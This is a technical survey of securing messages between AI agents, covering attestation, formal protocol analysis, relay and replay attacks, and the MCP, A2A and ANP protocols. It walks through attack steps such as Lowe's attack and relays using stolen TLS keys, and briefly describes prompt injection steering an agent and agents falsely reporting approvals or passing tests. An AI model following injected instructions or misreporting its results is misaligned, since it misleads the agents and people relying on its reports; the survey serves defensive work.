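# Message authenticity, provenance, freshness and side-channel resistance in communication between AI agents

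## Background: messages between agents and the four security goals

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action. It reads a request, calls other software, reads the results, and continues until it completes or abandons the task. Agents increasingly work together. For example, a customer-service agent asks a payments agent to issue a refund, or a planning agent hands a programming job to a coding agent. Each agent acts on messages from programs that its owner may not control. Work on securing these messages draws heavily on cryptography and hardware security, and much of it concerns four properties. Authenticity means that a message comes from the sender it names. Provenance means that the receiver can trace a result back to whatever produced it. Freshness means that evidence and permissions are current. Side-channel resistance means that the exchange does not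 leak information through side effects such as timing or packet size.

These properties are called message authenticity, provenance, freshness and side-channel resistance. They appear together in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of hardware protection for agents by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026). The definitions rely on some vocabulary from both fields, so this section introduces that vocabulary first.

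### Agents, tool calls and delegated tasks

Forough and colleagues define an agent as a system that, with little or no human intervention between steps, runs a planning loop, invokes external tools, reads and writes a lasting memory, and coordinates with other agents. Each of these activities adds text to the context window, the text that the model reads before it chooses its next action. The model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions hidden in a web page or an email. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in the agent's input, which the agent then follows.

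A tool call is a structured request from an agent to another program. The common format is the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The agent's client software first asks a tool server for its list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input schema. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server the tool's name and the arguments. In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client calls a weather lookup with the argument "New York", and the server replies with a few lines of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client then passes that text to the model. The July 2026 revision of MCP (Model Context Protocol, 2026) made every request self-contained, so any copy of a server can answer it without a shared session. MCP also keeps the full conversation with the host, the application that runs the agent, so a tool server cannot judge a request by the discussion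 that led up to it.

Delegating a task involves more than calling a tool, because the first agent hands over a goal and leaves the method to the second. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025 and which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, gives such tasks a common format. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects. An Agent Card is a file that describes an agent's identity and abilities, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is the unit of work, with an identifier and a state such as working, completed or failed. An artifact is the task's output. Under the A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can cooperate without access to each other's internal state, memory or tools. This makes cooperation between companies practical, but the delegating agent can rely only on the other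 agent's reports. A2A and MCP usually run together, since an agent that accepts an A2A task will often call MCP tools to carry it out.

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) combines all of this in a small example. Agent A, which deals with customers, asks agent B, which handles payments, to refund 120 dollars on order 81. A's message also states that Alice, who has the authority to do so, approved refunds of up to 200 dollars on this order, that the refund tests passed, and that A fetched the order from a particular web service. B must then decide whether to issue the refund.

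### The cryptographic tools

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short, fixed-length string. SHA-256, a common choice, always outputs 256 bits. Changing "120 dollars" to "121 dollars" in the input produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. Anyone who has the correct hash of a file can therefore check whether a copy matches. The hash alone doesn't show who sent the file, because anyone can compute one.

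A message authentication code (MAC) uses a secret key k that A and B share. A sends the message m with a tag t = MAC(k, m), and B recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. Someone without k cannot produce a valid tag for a forged or altered message. But B also has k and could have made the tag, so the tag does not prove to an auditor that A sent the message.

Digital signatures remove that limit. A signs with a private key that only A holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, including an auditor a year later. The receiver still has to know that the public key belongs to A. Many systems use a certificate for this, which is a statement signed by an authority that the key is A's.

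B cannot tell from any of this *when* A wrote the message. A signature stays valid after the message is recorded, so an attacker can send the recording again, which is called a replay. The standard countermeasure is a nonce, a value used only once. B can send A a random number and require it in the signed reply, or A can put a unique number in every message and B can reject any message whose number it has seen before.

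Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses, combines several of these tools. In the opening handshake, the server proves that it holds the private key for its certificate, and the two sides agree on new shared keys. TLS then encrypts and authenticates the data in both directions. In mutual TLS (mTLS), the client also proves its identity. This protection covers only one connection between two endpoints. If A's request reaches B through a third agent, there are two connections, and the third agent can read and rewrite everything. TLS also ordinarily leaves the approximate size and timing of the traffic visible.

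### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Keys have to be stored in some machine's memory. Agents often run in a rented cloud, where whoever controls the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) can ordinarily read that memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area that the processor isolates from the operating system and the hypervisor. Running programs in a TEE is called confidential computing.

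The products set the protection boundary in different places. Intel SGX protects selected parts of an application, in areas called enclaves. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits an existing agent service better but puts more software inside the boundary, and the user has to trust all of it. NVIDIA's H100 extends protection to the graphics processor, which holds model weights and intermediate results during inference. Forough and colleagues stress that protecting one component does not protect the rest of the pipeline, and an agent's storage and tools may be outside that protection.

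Isolation on a distant machine helps B only if B can check that it exists. Remote attestation is the procedure for checking, and its standard vocabulary comes from *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The system being examined, called the attester, produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its own state. The verifier appraises that evidence. The relying party receives the verifier's conclusion, called the attestation result, and acts on it. An endorser, typically the chip maker, vouches for the hardware to the verifier, and a reference value provider supplies it with the values that good evidence should contain. These are roles rather than machines, so one company can be both verifier and relying party.

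Suppose agent A runs in an SGX enclave, and B accepts requests only from the version of A that its owner has reviewed. The steps below follow the account of SGX in *An Exploratory Study of Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022). Other platforms differ in the details.

1. A's developer compiles the program and computes a hash of it, the measurement. The verifier keeps this as a reference value.
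2. The cloud machine loads the program into an enclave, and the processor measures what it has loaded.
3. The verifier sends a challenge that contains a nonce.
4. The enclave prepares a response: a manifest (a list of claims) and a public key for later confidential messages. It passes the manifest's hash to the processor.
5. The processor issues a report with the measurement and the manifest's hash, and protects it with a MAC. That works only inside the same machine. A special Intel enclave therefore checks the MAC and replaces it with a signature that a distant party can verify. The signed report is the evidence.
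6. The verifier checks the signature, compares the measurement with its reference value, and confirms that the manifest answers its own challenge.
7. B, as relying party, applies its own policy to the result and decides whether to deal with A.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways for B to get the result. In the passport model, A obtains it from the verifier and shows it to B. In the background-check model, A gives the raw evidence to B, and B forwards it to the verifier. A passport saves work because A can reuse it with many parties, but it may be out of date by the time A shows it, which is one reason attestation needs rules about age.

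B learns only that a program with a certain hash started on genuine hardware in a known configuration. If somebody had poisoned A's model before the developer measured it, every step above would still succeed.

### The four goals, and how each fails

Forough and colleagues list nine security goals. Five cover the confidentiality of inputs, the model and memory, and the integrity of execution and tool calls. The remaining four apply most directly to the messages agents send one another.

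In the survey, message authenticity means that a message between agents, or between an agent and a tool, comes from the claimed sender. Engineers generally use the term to mean also that the message has not been altered, since a MAC or a signature checks both. The refund request is not authentic if an unrelated process connects to B and writes A's name in the sender field. If B checks only the name, it pays the refund. B can prevent this by checking the signature against A's public key, as long as the attacker has not stolen A's private key.

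Provenance requires that B be able to find out where a message, a tool's output or the result of a delegated task originated, and which attested components shaped it along the way. For example, if A tells B that the tests passed, A may have run them itself, received a summary from a coding agent that ran them, or found the sentence in a log file that anyone could edit. B receives the same words in each case, with no pointer to a test run, the version of the code or the program that recorded the outcome. A's signature would establish that A sent the sentence, but not where A got it.

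Freshness means that attestation evidence, claims of delegated authority and returned results are neither stale nor replayed. Suppose Alice approves one 120-dollar refund on Monday, and her signed approval is valid for an hour. On Tuesday someone attaches the same approval to a second request. Her signature still verifies because the approval is unchanged, and if B checks neither the expiry time nor earlier use, another 120 dollars is paid out. A result can also be stale without the message being replayed. For example, tests may have passed on Monday before a programmer broke the code, and A may cite Monday's result in a new message. A nonce lets the recipient detect a copied message, but not an outdated result in a new one.

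Side-channel resistance is resilience to leakage through unintended signals. The survey's definition lists timing, caches, memory buses, page faults (which show when a program touches a given block of memory) and related hardware signals. Network traffic is easier to observe. When an agent handles a refund, looking up the order, fetching an approval and ordering the payment produce requests and replies of different lengths, in a typical sequence. Someone who has watched enough of these exchanges might recognise a refund without decrypting any of it. The formal definition doesn't include packet sizes, but Forough and colleagues count such traffic analysis among the leaks that TEEs don't prevent.

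### Four adversaries

Whether a defence works depends on whom it faces. The survey distinguishes four adversaries, which its authors rank by increasing strength.

| Adversary | Position | Where TEEs and attestation can help | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External attacker | Controls no privileged software; plants malicious inputs and watches visible behaviour | Keeping data confidential inside the protected area | The effect of malicious text on the model |
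| Compromised co-tenant | Runs a workload on the same cloud hardware, without control of the hypervisor | Stronger isolation of memory than in an ordinary virtual machine | Many timing, cache and other hardware leaks |
| Malicious infrastructure operator | Controls the hypervisor, scheduling, storage and hardware configuration | Confidentiality and integrity inside the TEE; partial authenticity, provenance and freshness | Truthfulness of outside services; availability; some rollbacks to an old state |
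| Compromised agent | Takes part in the workflow and lies, forges or replays | Attested identity, authenticated channels, partial provenance | Honesty of an authenticated peer; trust across several hops |

Confidential computing is mainly meant to protect against the infrastructure operator. In the refund case, that means stopping the cloud company, or an intruder in its management system, from reading A's keys out of memory. Outsiders are still a significant threat despite their place in the ranking. A customer who controls no machine can hide instructions in an email, and if A follows them, B is dealing with a compromised agent.

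The protections in the table also depend on four assumptions that Forough and colleagues state: the hardware's root of trust behaves as specified, the measured code is the code the relying party meant to trust, the cryptography is secure, and the verifier does its checks properly. Invasive physical attacks remain a residual risk.

### Why an authentic message can be false

Even if the refund request carries A's valid signature, arrives for the first time, and comes from an attested copy of A, Alice may not have approved anything. The customer's email might have contained a line claiming her approval, which A then repeated to B. Or A's model might have reported a success when the test tool returned an error. Ghosh notes that language models make this kind of mistake without any attacker. Authentication confirms that the message came from A, but A itself may be wrong, and its signature is still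 valid on a false statement.

The same gap exists between ordinary web services, but it is narrower. A conventional payment service runs fixed code, separate from the data it handles, so the other side can predict much of what it will do from knowing which code is running. In an agent, the incoming text influences which tools it calls and what it reports, so an email can change the agent's behaviour while the measurement still matches. Forough and colleagues accordingly warn that attested identity does not guarantee truthfulness.

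The problem gets worse as a request passes through more agents. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents and tools through which a task and its authority pass. Conventional services can pass each other tokens that state exact permissions, but agents often pass on the user's intention as prose, which any agent along the way can misread or change. For example, Alice might tell one agent to "sort out order 81", and the request might reach B three agents later as an approved refund of 120 dollars, even if every message was authentic. According to the survey, no standard mechanism proves that the final action stayed within what the user authorised.

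B could instead require evidence from somebody other than A, such as a record of Alice's decision in a log that A cannot write to. Ghosh, who is promoting his own protocol, takes this approach. B then has to trust the log keeper instead of A, which is an improvement if A cannot interfere with the log keeper. Even an accurate log shows only that Alice approved the refund at some point, and she may have changed her mind since.

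## What formal models prove about authentication and attestation

A protocol can use sound signatures and encryption at every step and still leave an agent communicating with the wrong party. Researchers look for such mistakes with formal models. They write the protocol as a set of rules, add an attacker, and check whether any sequence of steps leads to a bad outcome. A negative result covers every sequence the model allows, including those nobody would have thought to test.

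Formal models usually assume an attacker based on a 1983 paper by Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. The Dolev-Yao attacker controls the network. It reads every message, can block, delay, copy or redirect it, and can write new ones. It can also take part under its own name with its own valid keys. But it cannot break the cryptography, so a ciphertext can be decrypted only with the right key, and nobody can forge a signature or guess a nonce. The attacker's knowledge therefore grows by fixed rules. From a ciphertext and its key it learns the plaintext, and from a plaintext and any public key it can make a new ciphertext. Software can apply these rules, which makes automatic proofs possible.

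This attacker matches two of the four adversaries described earlier: the outsider, if he can tamper with the network, and the compromised agent. A cloud operator who reads keys from memory has more power, and the model includes him only if the researcher adds a rule giving the attacker those keys. Several of the analyses below include such a rule.

### Four levels of authentication

Gavin Lowe showed in 1997 that "B has authenticated A" can mean several different guarantees. The table gives four of them from B's side, for a protocol that A starts and B answers. Each guarantee applies whenever B finishes a run (one pass through the protocol's messages) that appears to be with A.

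| Property | Guarantee | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | A has run the protocol at some point | A was running it with somebody else |
| Weak agreement | A has run the protocol, apparently with B | A and B have different amounts for the refund |
| Non-injective agreement on data d | A has run the protocol as initiator, apparently with B, and both hold the same values for d | B accepts several times what A sent once |
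| Injective agreement on data d | The same, and each of B's runs matches a different run of A | A's message arrives very late |

Modellers state these properties precisely by placing markers called events in the protocol. Running(A, B, d) records that A has started a run with B using data d. Commit(B, A, d) records that B has finished a run, apparently with A, and accepted d. Non-injective agreement requires an earlier Running(A, B, d) for every Commit(B, A, d). Injective agreement also requires each Commit event to have its own Running event.

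Injective agreement adds protection against replay. Suppose A signs the request "B, refund 120 dollars on order 81" once, and an attacker delivers it twice, so B pays out 240 dollars. Non-injective agreement holds because each of the two Commit events has an earlier Running event. Injective agreement fails because both Commits rely on the same Running. A nonce in the signed request would restore injective agreement.

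Injective agreement puts no limit on delay, so an attacker can hold back the only copy of a request for days without violating the property. Sardar (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols*, therefore adds "recent" versions of the agreement properties. He also objects to including weak agreement in the hierarchy of these properties, because it requires the responder to know who the initiator is. An ordinary web server cannot meet that requirement, since most TLS clients present no certificate. Sardar's own hierarchy uses one-way authentication, in which the client learns the server's identity but the server learns nothing about the client.

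### Lowe's attack, with three agents

Two years before he published the hierarchy, Lowe found an attack on Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder's 1978 protocol, which uses public-key encryption to convince two parties of each other's presence. Here enc(B; x) means x encrypted with B's public key, and n1 and n2 are nonces. An honest run between A and B has three messages.

1. A sends B enc(B; n1, A).
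2. B replies with enc(A; n1, n2).
3. A returns enc(B; n2).

Only A can decrypt the reply and recover n2, so B concludes from the last message that it is dealing with A. Another agent, C, tracks parcels for a courier company. A has a legitimate reason to contact C, but C is dishonest.

1. A starts a run with C and sends enc(C; n1, A).
2. C decrypts this and sends B enc(B; n1, A).
3. B takes this for a request from A and replies with enc(A; n1, n2). C intercepts the reply but cannot read it.
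4. C forwards the reply to A unchanged. A finds n1 inside, as it expects from C.
5. A returns the other nonce to C as enc(C; n2).
6. C decrypts it and sends B enc(B; n2).

B has now finished a run, apparently with A. If the two nonces serve as the secret that authenticates later messages, C can order refunds in A's name. A was running the protocol, but with C, so aliveness holds and weak agreement fails. C used A to decrypt a message from a different conversation, without breaking any encryption.

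Lowe's repair only adds B's name to B's reply, which becomes enc(A; n1, n2, B). A is expecting an answer from C, so it stops when it sees B's name.

The attack works only because A is willing to talk to a dishonest party. That may have seemed unlikely among a fixed group of office computers in 1978, but it is a routine risk for agents that look up unfamiliar agents and hand them tasks.

### A relay attack on attestation

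Attestation has a similar weakness, because evidence about a machine is not by itself tied to any particular connection. Suppose A will send Alice's payment details to B only after receiving evidence that B runs the reviewed code in a TEE. *Separate but Together* (Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens if an attacker M has the private key for B's TLS certificate. M might have obtained it from the cloud provider, if the provider handles the key, or through a bug such as Heartbleed, which leaked the memory of web servers.

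1. A opens a TLS connection to B's address and sends a nonce for the evidence.
2. M intercepts the connection, presents B's certificate, and completes the handshake with the stolen key.
3. M contacts the real B and passes on A's nonce.
4. B's hardware signs evidence that contains the nonce and B's measurement.
5. M passes the evidence to A.
6. A checks the hardware's signature, the measurement and the nonce, finds all of them correct, and sends the payment details to M.

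The nonce ensures that the evidence is new, but here the evidence came from a machine that is not at the other end of the connection. Ménétrey, Yuhala and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs*, call the remedy by its standard name, channel binding, which checks that the party on the channel is the party that went through attestation.

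One way to do this is to bind the evidence to a key. B generates a key pair inside the TEE and puts a hash of the public key in a field of the evidence that B's software can fill. A then checks that this hash matches the key used to secure the handshake. M does not have B's private key, so it has to use another key, and the hashes differ. This protection fails if B's private key leaks from the TEE, because M can then use it on its own machine and relay B's evidence as before.

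Weinhold and colleagues bind the evidence to the session instead. In the TLS 1.3 handshake, A picks a secret number x and sends g^x, and B picks a secret number y and sends g^y. Both can compute g^xy, but an eavesdropper who sees only g^x and g^y cannot. B's software hashes the handshake messages, A's nonce and g^xy, and the hardware includes this hash in the signed evidence. A computes the same hash and checks that it matches the one in the evidence.

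M can pass g^x and g^y along unchanged, but then it doesn't know g^xy and cannot read the traffic. If it instead substitutes its own value, g^m, in both directions, A shares g^xm with M and B shares g^my with M, so B's evidence contains a hash that A does not expect. M cannot make B's hardware sign the hash A expects, because the code that computes the hash runs inside the TEE and is part of the measurement. Weinhold and colleagues argue that the hash must include the secret, because the handshake messages are public and hashing them alone would leave room for a relay.

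Their design adds no round trips and no second layer of encryption. It also limits the harm from a stolen certificate key, because A rejects the evidence from a thief's server unless that server runs the software A expects on genuine TEE hardware.

### Attestation before, during and after the handshake

Designers of attested TLS, which combines TLS with remote attestation, can place the evidence at three points. Intel's RA-TLS prepares it before any client connects and puts it in the server's certificate. This saves work because one piece of evidence serves many connections. But the client cannot contribute a nonce, and Sardar notes in slides from June 2025 that the evidence is not fresh for each session and does not cover the integrity of the running system.

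A protocol can instead carry the evidence in the handshake itself. The client sends a nonce in its first message, and the server returns evidence along with its certificate. The client then knows both the server's identity and its software before it sends any data. Weinhold and colleagues' protocol works this way, as does a series of internet drafts known as TLS-a. However, the server has to produce its evidence before the handshake is complete. Sardar (2026) identifies this as the core problem, because the evidence becomes attached to a peer that the client has not yet authenticated.

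The server can also send its evidence over the open connection after an ordinary handshake. Both sides derive a value from the finished session, and the server includes that value in the evidence. They can repeat this an hour later without reconnecting. This requires at least one more exchange, and A has to hold back Alice's details until the evidence arrives.

### What the formal analyses found

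Most of the formal work on these designs uses ProVerif. The researcher describes the protocol in a small formal language, marks the events, and states the property to be proved. ProVerif then tries to prove that property for any number of simultaneous runs. If the proof fails, it can often produce a step-by-step attack, but it may also end without an answer.

Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden has contributed much of this work. With Thomas Fossati, Simon Frost and Shale Xiong, he published a 2024 analysis of attestation in Intel TDX and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), both of which isolate whole virtual machines. They modelled how the platform receives its keys and starts up, as well as the attestation protocol. With the start-up phase included, the analysis found that integrity, freshness and secrecy failed for the set of components that Intel tells users to trust. A model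 of the attestation protocol alone could not have revealed this, so formal results of this kind depend a good deal on the stage at which the model begins.

Sardar checked attested TLS against separate goals for the evidence, for TLS, and for the two combined. The table gives his November 2025 results for an interoperable version of RA-TLS and for TLS-a.

| Goal | RA-TLS (before the handshake) | TLS-a (during the handshake) |
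|---|---|---|
| Integrity of the evidence | Holds | Holds |
| Freshness of the evidence | Fails | Holds |
| Secrecy of the attestation key, the server's temporary key and the client's encryption key | Holds | Holds |
| Authentication of the server | Fails | Fails |
| Binding of the evidence to the connection's keys | Fails | Fails |
| Agreement on all attestation and TLS values | Fails | Fails |

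*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) explains that server authentication fails because both designs use evidence *in place of* the ordinary certificate. The server signs the handshake with a temporary key backed by the evidence, and no certificate authority vouches for the machine. An attacker can therefore divert A's connection to a different server that runs the same software in a genuine TEE, and A accepts it because the measurement matches. If the payments agent is open source, for example, a copy might run in another company's data centre, connected to a different bank account. Using an ordinary certificate alongside the evidence would prevent the diversion.

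The binding goal is that if A accepted evidence e on a connection with secret s, and B produced the same e on a connection with secret t, then s = t. In a relay, s and t differ, so the goal fails.

Sardar also tested five repairs for TLS-a. All five restored server authentication, but only the one that mixed a value from the handshake's shared secret into the evidence achieved any binding. It bound the evidence to the shared secret and to the keys that encrypt the handshake, but not to the keys that encrypt application data. TLS derives the application keys from a hash of the whole handshake, including the message that carries the evidence, so the evidence cannot contain them. Exploiting this gap seems to require two connections with the same secret but different later messages, which would be hard to arrange with strong parameters.

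Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet then examined seven values that designers put into the evidence to bind it during the handshake. These were the client's TLS nonce, its attestation nonce, a value computed from the client's first message, the server's public key, and three combinations. Using ProVerif, they found that all seven were open to relay attacks. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finding led to a public vulnerability record, CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers first told a vendor in October 2025. By September 2026, the companies Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys had published advisories, and Privasys had moved to attestation after the handshake.

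The severity of this depends on whether an attacker can extract a key that should never leave the TEE, because the vulnerability record describes relay attacks "via extracted ephemeral TLS keys". Weinhold and colleagues, including Sardar, wrote a year earlier that every design they surveyed resists relays if neither the TLS key nor the attestation key leaks. That is compatible with Sardar's finding, because his threat model lets each key leak and his binding goal must hold even then, though his server-authentication goal makes an exception for that case.

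The argument for this strict standard is that keys do leak. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues point to cloned virtual machines that repeat their random numbers, and to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors that could make them return poor random numbers while reporting success. An attacker who can predict B's key does not need to break into the TEE. This is a fair reason to prefer a binding that still holds after a key leaks, but it does not show that relay attacks are easy against a server whose keys are still secret.

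Their stronger recommendation that everyone abandon attestation during the handshake goes further than the proofs, because none of the seven failed values contains the shared secret. Weinhold and colleagues' design includes the secret and also runs during the handshake. Sardar co-wrote the leading proposal for attestation after the handshake, and its formal analysis was unfinished when he presented it at the IETF (2026) meeting in March. The underlying paper passed peer review, and according to the draft, other participants have independently reproduced the relay attacks.

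Another gap is that the relay models cover only servers that authenticate to clients. When A asks B for a refund, A is the client and B needs assurance about A, so the models don't cover this case.

### The IETF drafts and the agent use case

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has set up the Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT) working group on these questions. The group's early charter text calls for evidence that is fresh for each connection and for formal analysis in parallel with the specification. Sardar believes that no earlier IETF working group had formal analysis in its charter.

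No standard exists yet. In late September 2026, the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page listed only one document that the group had adopted, a statement of goals and use cases. The rival protocols were still individual proposals. *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Sheffer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that performs attestation during the handshake and, in recent versions, can repeat it afterwards. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues reply that attestation during the handshake still lacks a shared secret, and that attestation after the handshake would be enough on its own. The wider group may not have followed the argument closely. When the chairs asked in March who had read the latest version of the handshake proposal, 7 people answered yes and 19 no, according to the minutes of the IETF's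 *SEAT Working Group meeting*.

*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, 2026) includes a use case for AI agents. Mihalcea notes that an agent's model, enabled tools and prompt template can change without any change to the program, and usually change more often than the platform beneath it. In the use case, an agent that has kept a connection open must present new evidence of its current capabilities, policy settings and permissions before it takes a high-impact action such as starting a payment. The evidence must be bound to that connection, and the two sides should be able to do this without a new handshake.

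For the refund, B's payment service would thus learn which tools and permissions were in force just before the money moved, which is much more useful than a measurement from the morning. An attacker could still change the configuration between attestation and payment, and Mihalcea concedes that frequent attestation shortens this interval but cannot remove it. The evidence must also include the prompt and the tool settings, because a hash of the program alone would stay the same if an operator gave the agent a new tool.

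### Outside the models

ProVerif represents messages as symbols and does not model their length or timing. It therefore omits the difference in size between encrypted requests of 200 and 20,000 bytes, and the extra time a server may take to reject one kind of key rather than another. A proof of secrecy in ProVerif gives no assurance against leaks through packet sizes, timing or caches. If a side channel exposes the attestation key, even the integrity of evidence fails in Sardar's model. His analysis also assumes that the hardware reports its claims correctly and that the relying party holds the right reference values.

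Programmers can also implement a sound protocol incorrectly. In August 2026 Cocos AI published an advisory, rated 9.1 for severity, for software that could accept AMD evidence whose binding field was empty or missing. A binding value is useless if the client doesn't require it. Formal analysis of the protocol would have missed this flaw, though Sardar and his co-authors have a point when they say that code reviews without formal analysis miss subtle protocol flaws.

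A formal model also does not represent whether an agent's statements are true. Every property in Lowe's hierarchy can hold for the refund request even if Alice approved nothing. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues caution A2A users that evidence about an agent's technical state does not show whether its authority is appropriate for the interaction. Ghosh's Proof-Carrying Messages extend formal proof a little further by tying claims to recorded events.

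## What the protocols specify and what deployed systems do

MCP and A2A use few of the mechanisms in those models. Both run over ordinary web connections, with TLS for encryption and usually OAuth for permissions. OAuth is a family of web standards that lets a program act for a user without holding the user's password. Neither protocol requires agents to sign the messages they exchange. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP), a smaller open-source project, has agents sign their requests.

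| | MCP (July 2026) | A2A 1.0 | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proves an identity | Server, by TLS certificate; client, by an optional token | Server, by TLS certificate; client, by the method its peer's Agent Card names | Server, by TLS certificate; client, by a key published at its web domain |
| What the sender signs | No messages | The Agent Card, optionally | The HTTP request |
| Protection against replay | TLS within one connection; otherwise the server's own checks | TLS within one connection; otherwise the agent's own checks | A timestamp and nonce under the signature, if the receiver checks them |
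| Origin of a result | The server's name for itself, recommended but unsigned | An unsigned artifact from the agent that ran the task | Outside the request signature |

All three leave the size and timing of messages to whatever carries them, so side-channel resistance does not appear in the table.

### Tokens in MCP

Suppose agent A wants to use a refund tool on a payment company's MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the following sequence.

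1. A's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that names its authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
2. The client records the authorization server's identity and opens Alice's browser there.
3. Alice logs in and approves. The authorization server sends a code back to the client through the browser.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token and names the MCP server on which it will use it.
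5. The client attaches the token to every request. The server checks that the token is valid and that its audience, the server it was issued for, is itself.

This is a bearer token, so it works for whoever holds it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that a thief who copies it from a log can send requests that look legitimate. The token also isn't tied to the content of the request. A program that handles the decrypted traffic between A and the server could change $120 to $1,200, and the token would still be valid.

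The mechanism is optional and applies only to servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server, which the host starts as a process on the user's machine, should take its credentials from that machine's environment instead.

MCP had no authorization rules at first. According to Tenable's *AI Security*, the March 2025 revision added OAuth support. The June revision removed the default addresses, which Descope, a vendor of login software, describes. The other changes below come from the MCP changelogs for June 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

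| Revision | Change to authorization | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rules | Each developer chose a method, or none |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1, with default addresses for logging in and getting tokens | Remote servers got a common way to check callers |
| June 2025 | Servers must identify their authorization server; clients must name the server each token is for | A malicious server can no longer easily collect tokens that work elsewhere |
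| November 2025 | Clients can request further permissions when they need them | Users can grant less in advance |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorization server sent a reply, and keep each one's credentials separate | Closes most of the room for mix-up attacks |

A mix-up attack resembles Lowe's attack on Needham and Schroeder's protocol. Suppose the dishonest parcel agent C runs an authorization server that A's client also uses. Alice starts to log in with C, and C redirects her browser to the payment company's honest authorization server. That server issues a code. The client treats the code as coming from C and sends it to C's server. Like Lowe's repair, the July rule adds a name. The client compares the issuer's name in the reply with the name it recorded at the start, and stops if they differ.

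The new check still has a gap because authorization servers *should* include their name but don't have to. If a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it does, the client continues without it. MCP's maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision.

WorkOS (2026), another vendor of login software, says many developers still don't name the target server or check the token's audience, both of which have been required since June 2025. A server that doesn't check the audience may accept a token that Alice granted for something else.

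### Repeated requests and unsigned labels

Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, every request should include the client's name and version, and every result should include the server's. These help operators find faults, but any program can supply any name. The revision also documents a convention for trace identifiers, which let operators match log entries from several services. The matched entries partly record a result's path, but the identifiers are unsigned, and a dishonest server can drop or invent them.

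Each request also has an ID, which pairs the reply with the request but doesn't protect against replay. One of the July changes makes duplicate requests more likely even without an attacker. If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the client must send the request again under a new ID. Suppose the payment server has already refunded 120 dollars when the connection drops. A's client repeats the call, the server treats it as a new request, and the customer receives 240 dollars in total.

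The usual remedy is to make the tool idempotent, meaning that a second identical call has no further effect. The refund tool might require a reference number and pay only once for each. The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, warns that MCP doesn't enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it. A server can label a tool idempotent, but such labels are hints, as Model Context Protocol (2026) explained in a March blog post.

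The NSA also notes that MCP relies on TLS and does not itself check message integrity. It advises developers to add signatures, expiry times and replay protection inside the messages. The July changelog contains none of these. The current text now requires authorization servers to regularly replace refresh tokens (which a client uses to get new access tokens) for apps that cannot store a secret securely, and recommends that they keep access tokens short-lived. The NSA's complaint that MCP has no binding rules on token lifetimes is therefore too broad for the current text.

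### Signed Agent Cards

In A2A, a client decides whom to deal with by reading an Agent Card. specification.website lists the card's signature among the optional fields.

The card is in JSON, a text format. Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, and the two versions then have different hashes. The publisher therefore converts the card to a canonical form, which has fixed rules for spacing and field order, and signs that. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, the signature includes the key's identifier and can include an address for fetching the key. The client rebuilds the canonical form, fetches the key and checks the signature.

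As with any signature, the client still has to know that the key belongs to the payment company. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* notes that operators must decide for themselves which signers to accept, where to get their keys, and what to do when a key is revoked. The task server Bernstein, for example, publishes its card and verification keys under the same web address. An attacker who takes over that site can replace both, and the forged card will verify. When a client fetches the card directly from that site, the signature adds little to the assurance the TLS certificate already provides. The signature is more useful when the client gets the card from a directory or through a gateway, if it already knows the right key.

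Some software keeps the signing key on the running server. AG2, a framework for building agents, can adapt a card to each request and sign the new version. The signature matches whatever the server sent, including any changes made by an intruder who controls the server.

Because unsigned cards are valid, an attacker who can alter an agent's card in a directory can delete its signature, and a client that checks signatures only when they are present will accept the altered card. The required fields also don't include an expiry date, so an old card may still verify after the agent has moved or lost a permission. A client can protect itself by refusing unsigned cards from publishers known to sign and by fetching fresh copies.

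The card signature covers only the card, so A2A's tasks, messages and artifacts are unsigned under this scheme. If B returns an artifact recording that the refund went through, A can tell from the TLS connection that it came from B's server. If A then forwards the artifact to Alice's accounting agent, that agent can't tell from the artifact where it came from.

### Signed requests in ANP

ANP goes further by having each agent sign its requests under RFC 9421, an IETF standard for signatures on HTTP messages. ANP identifies each agent by a name built on a web domain, which hosts a document with the agent's public key.

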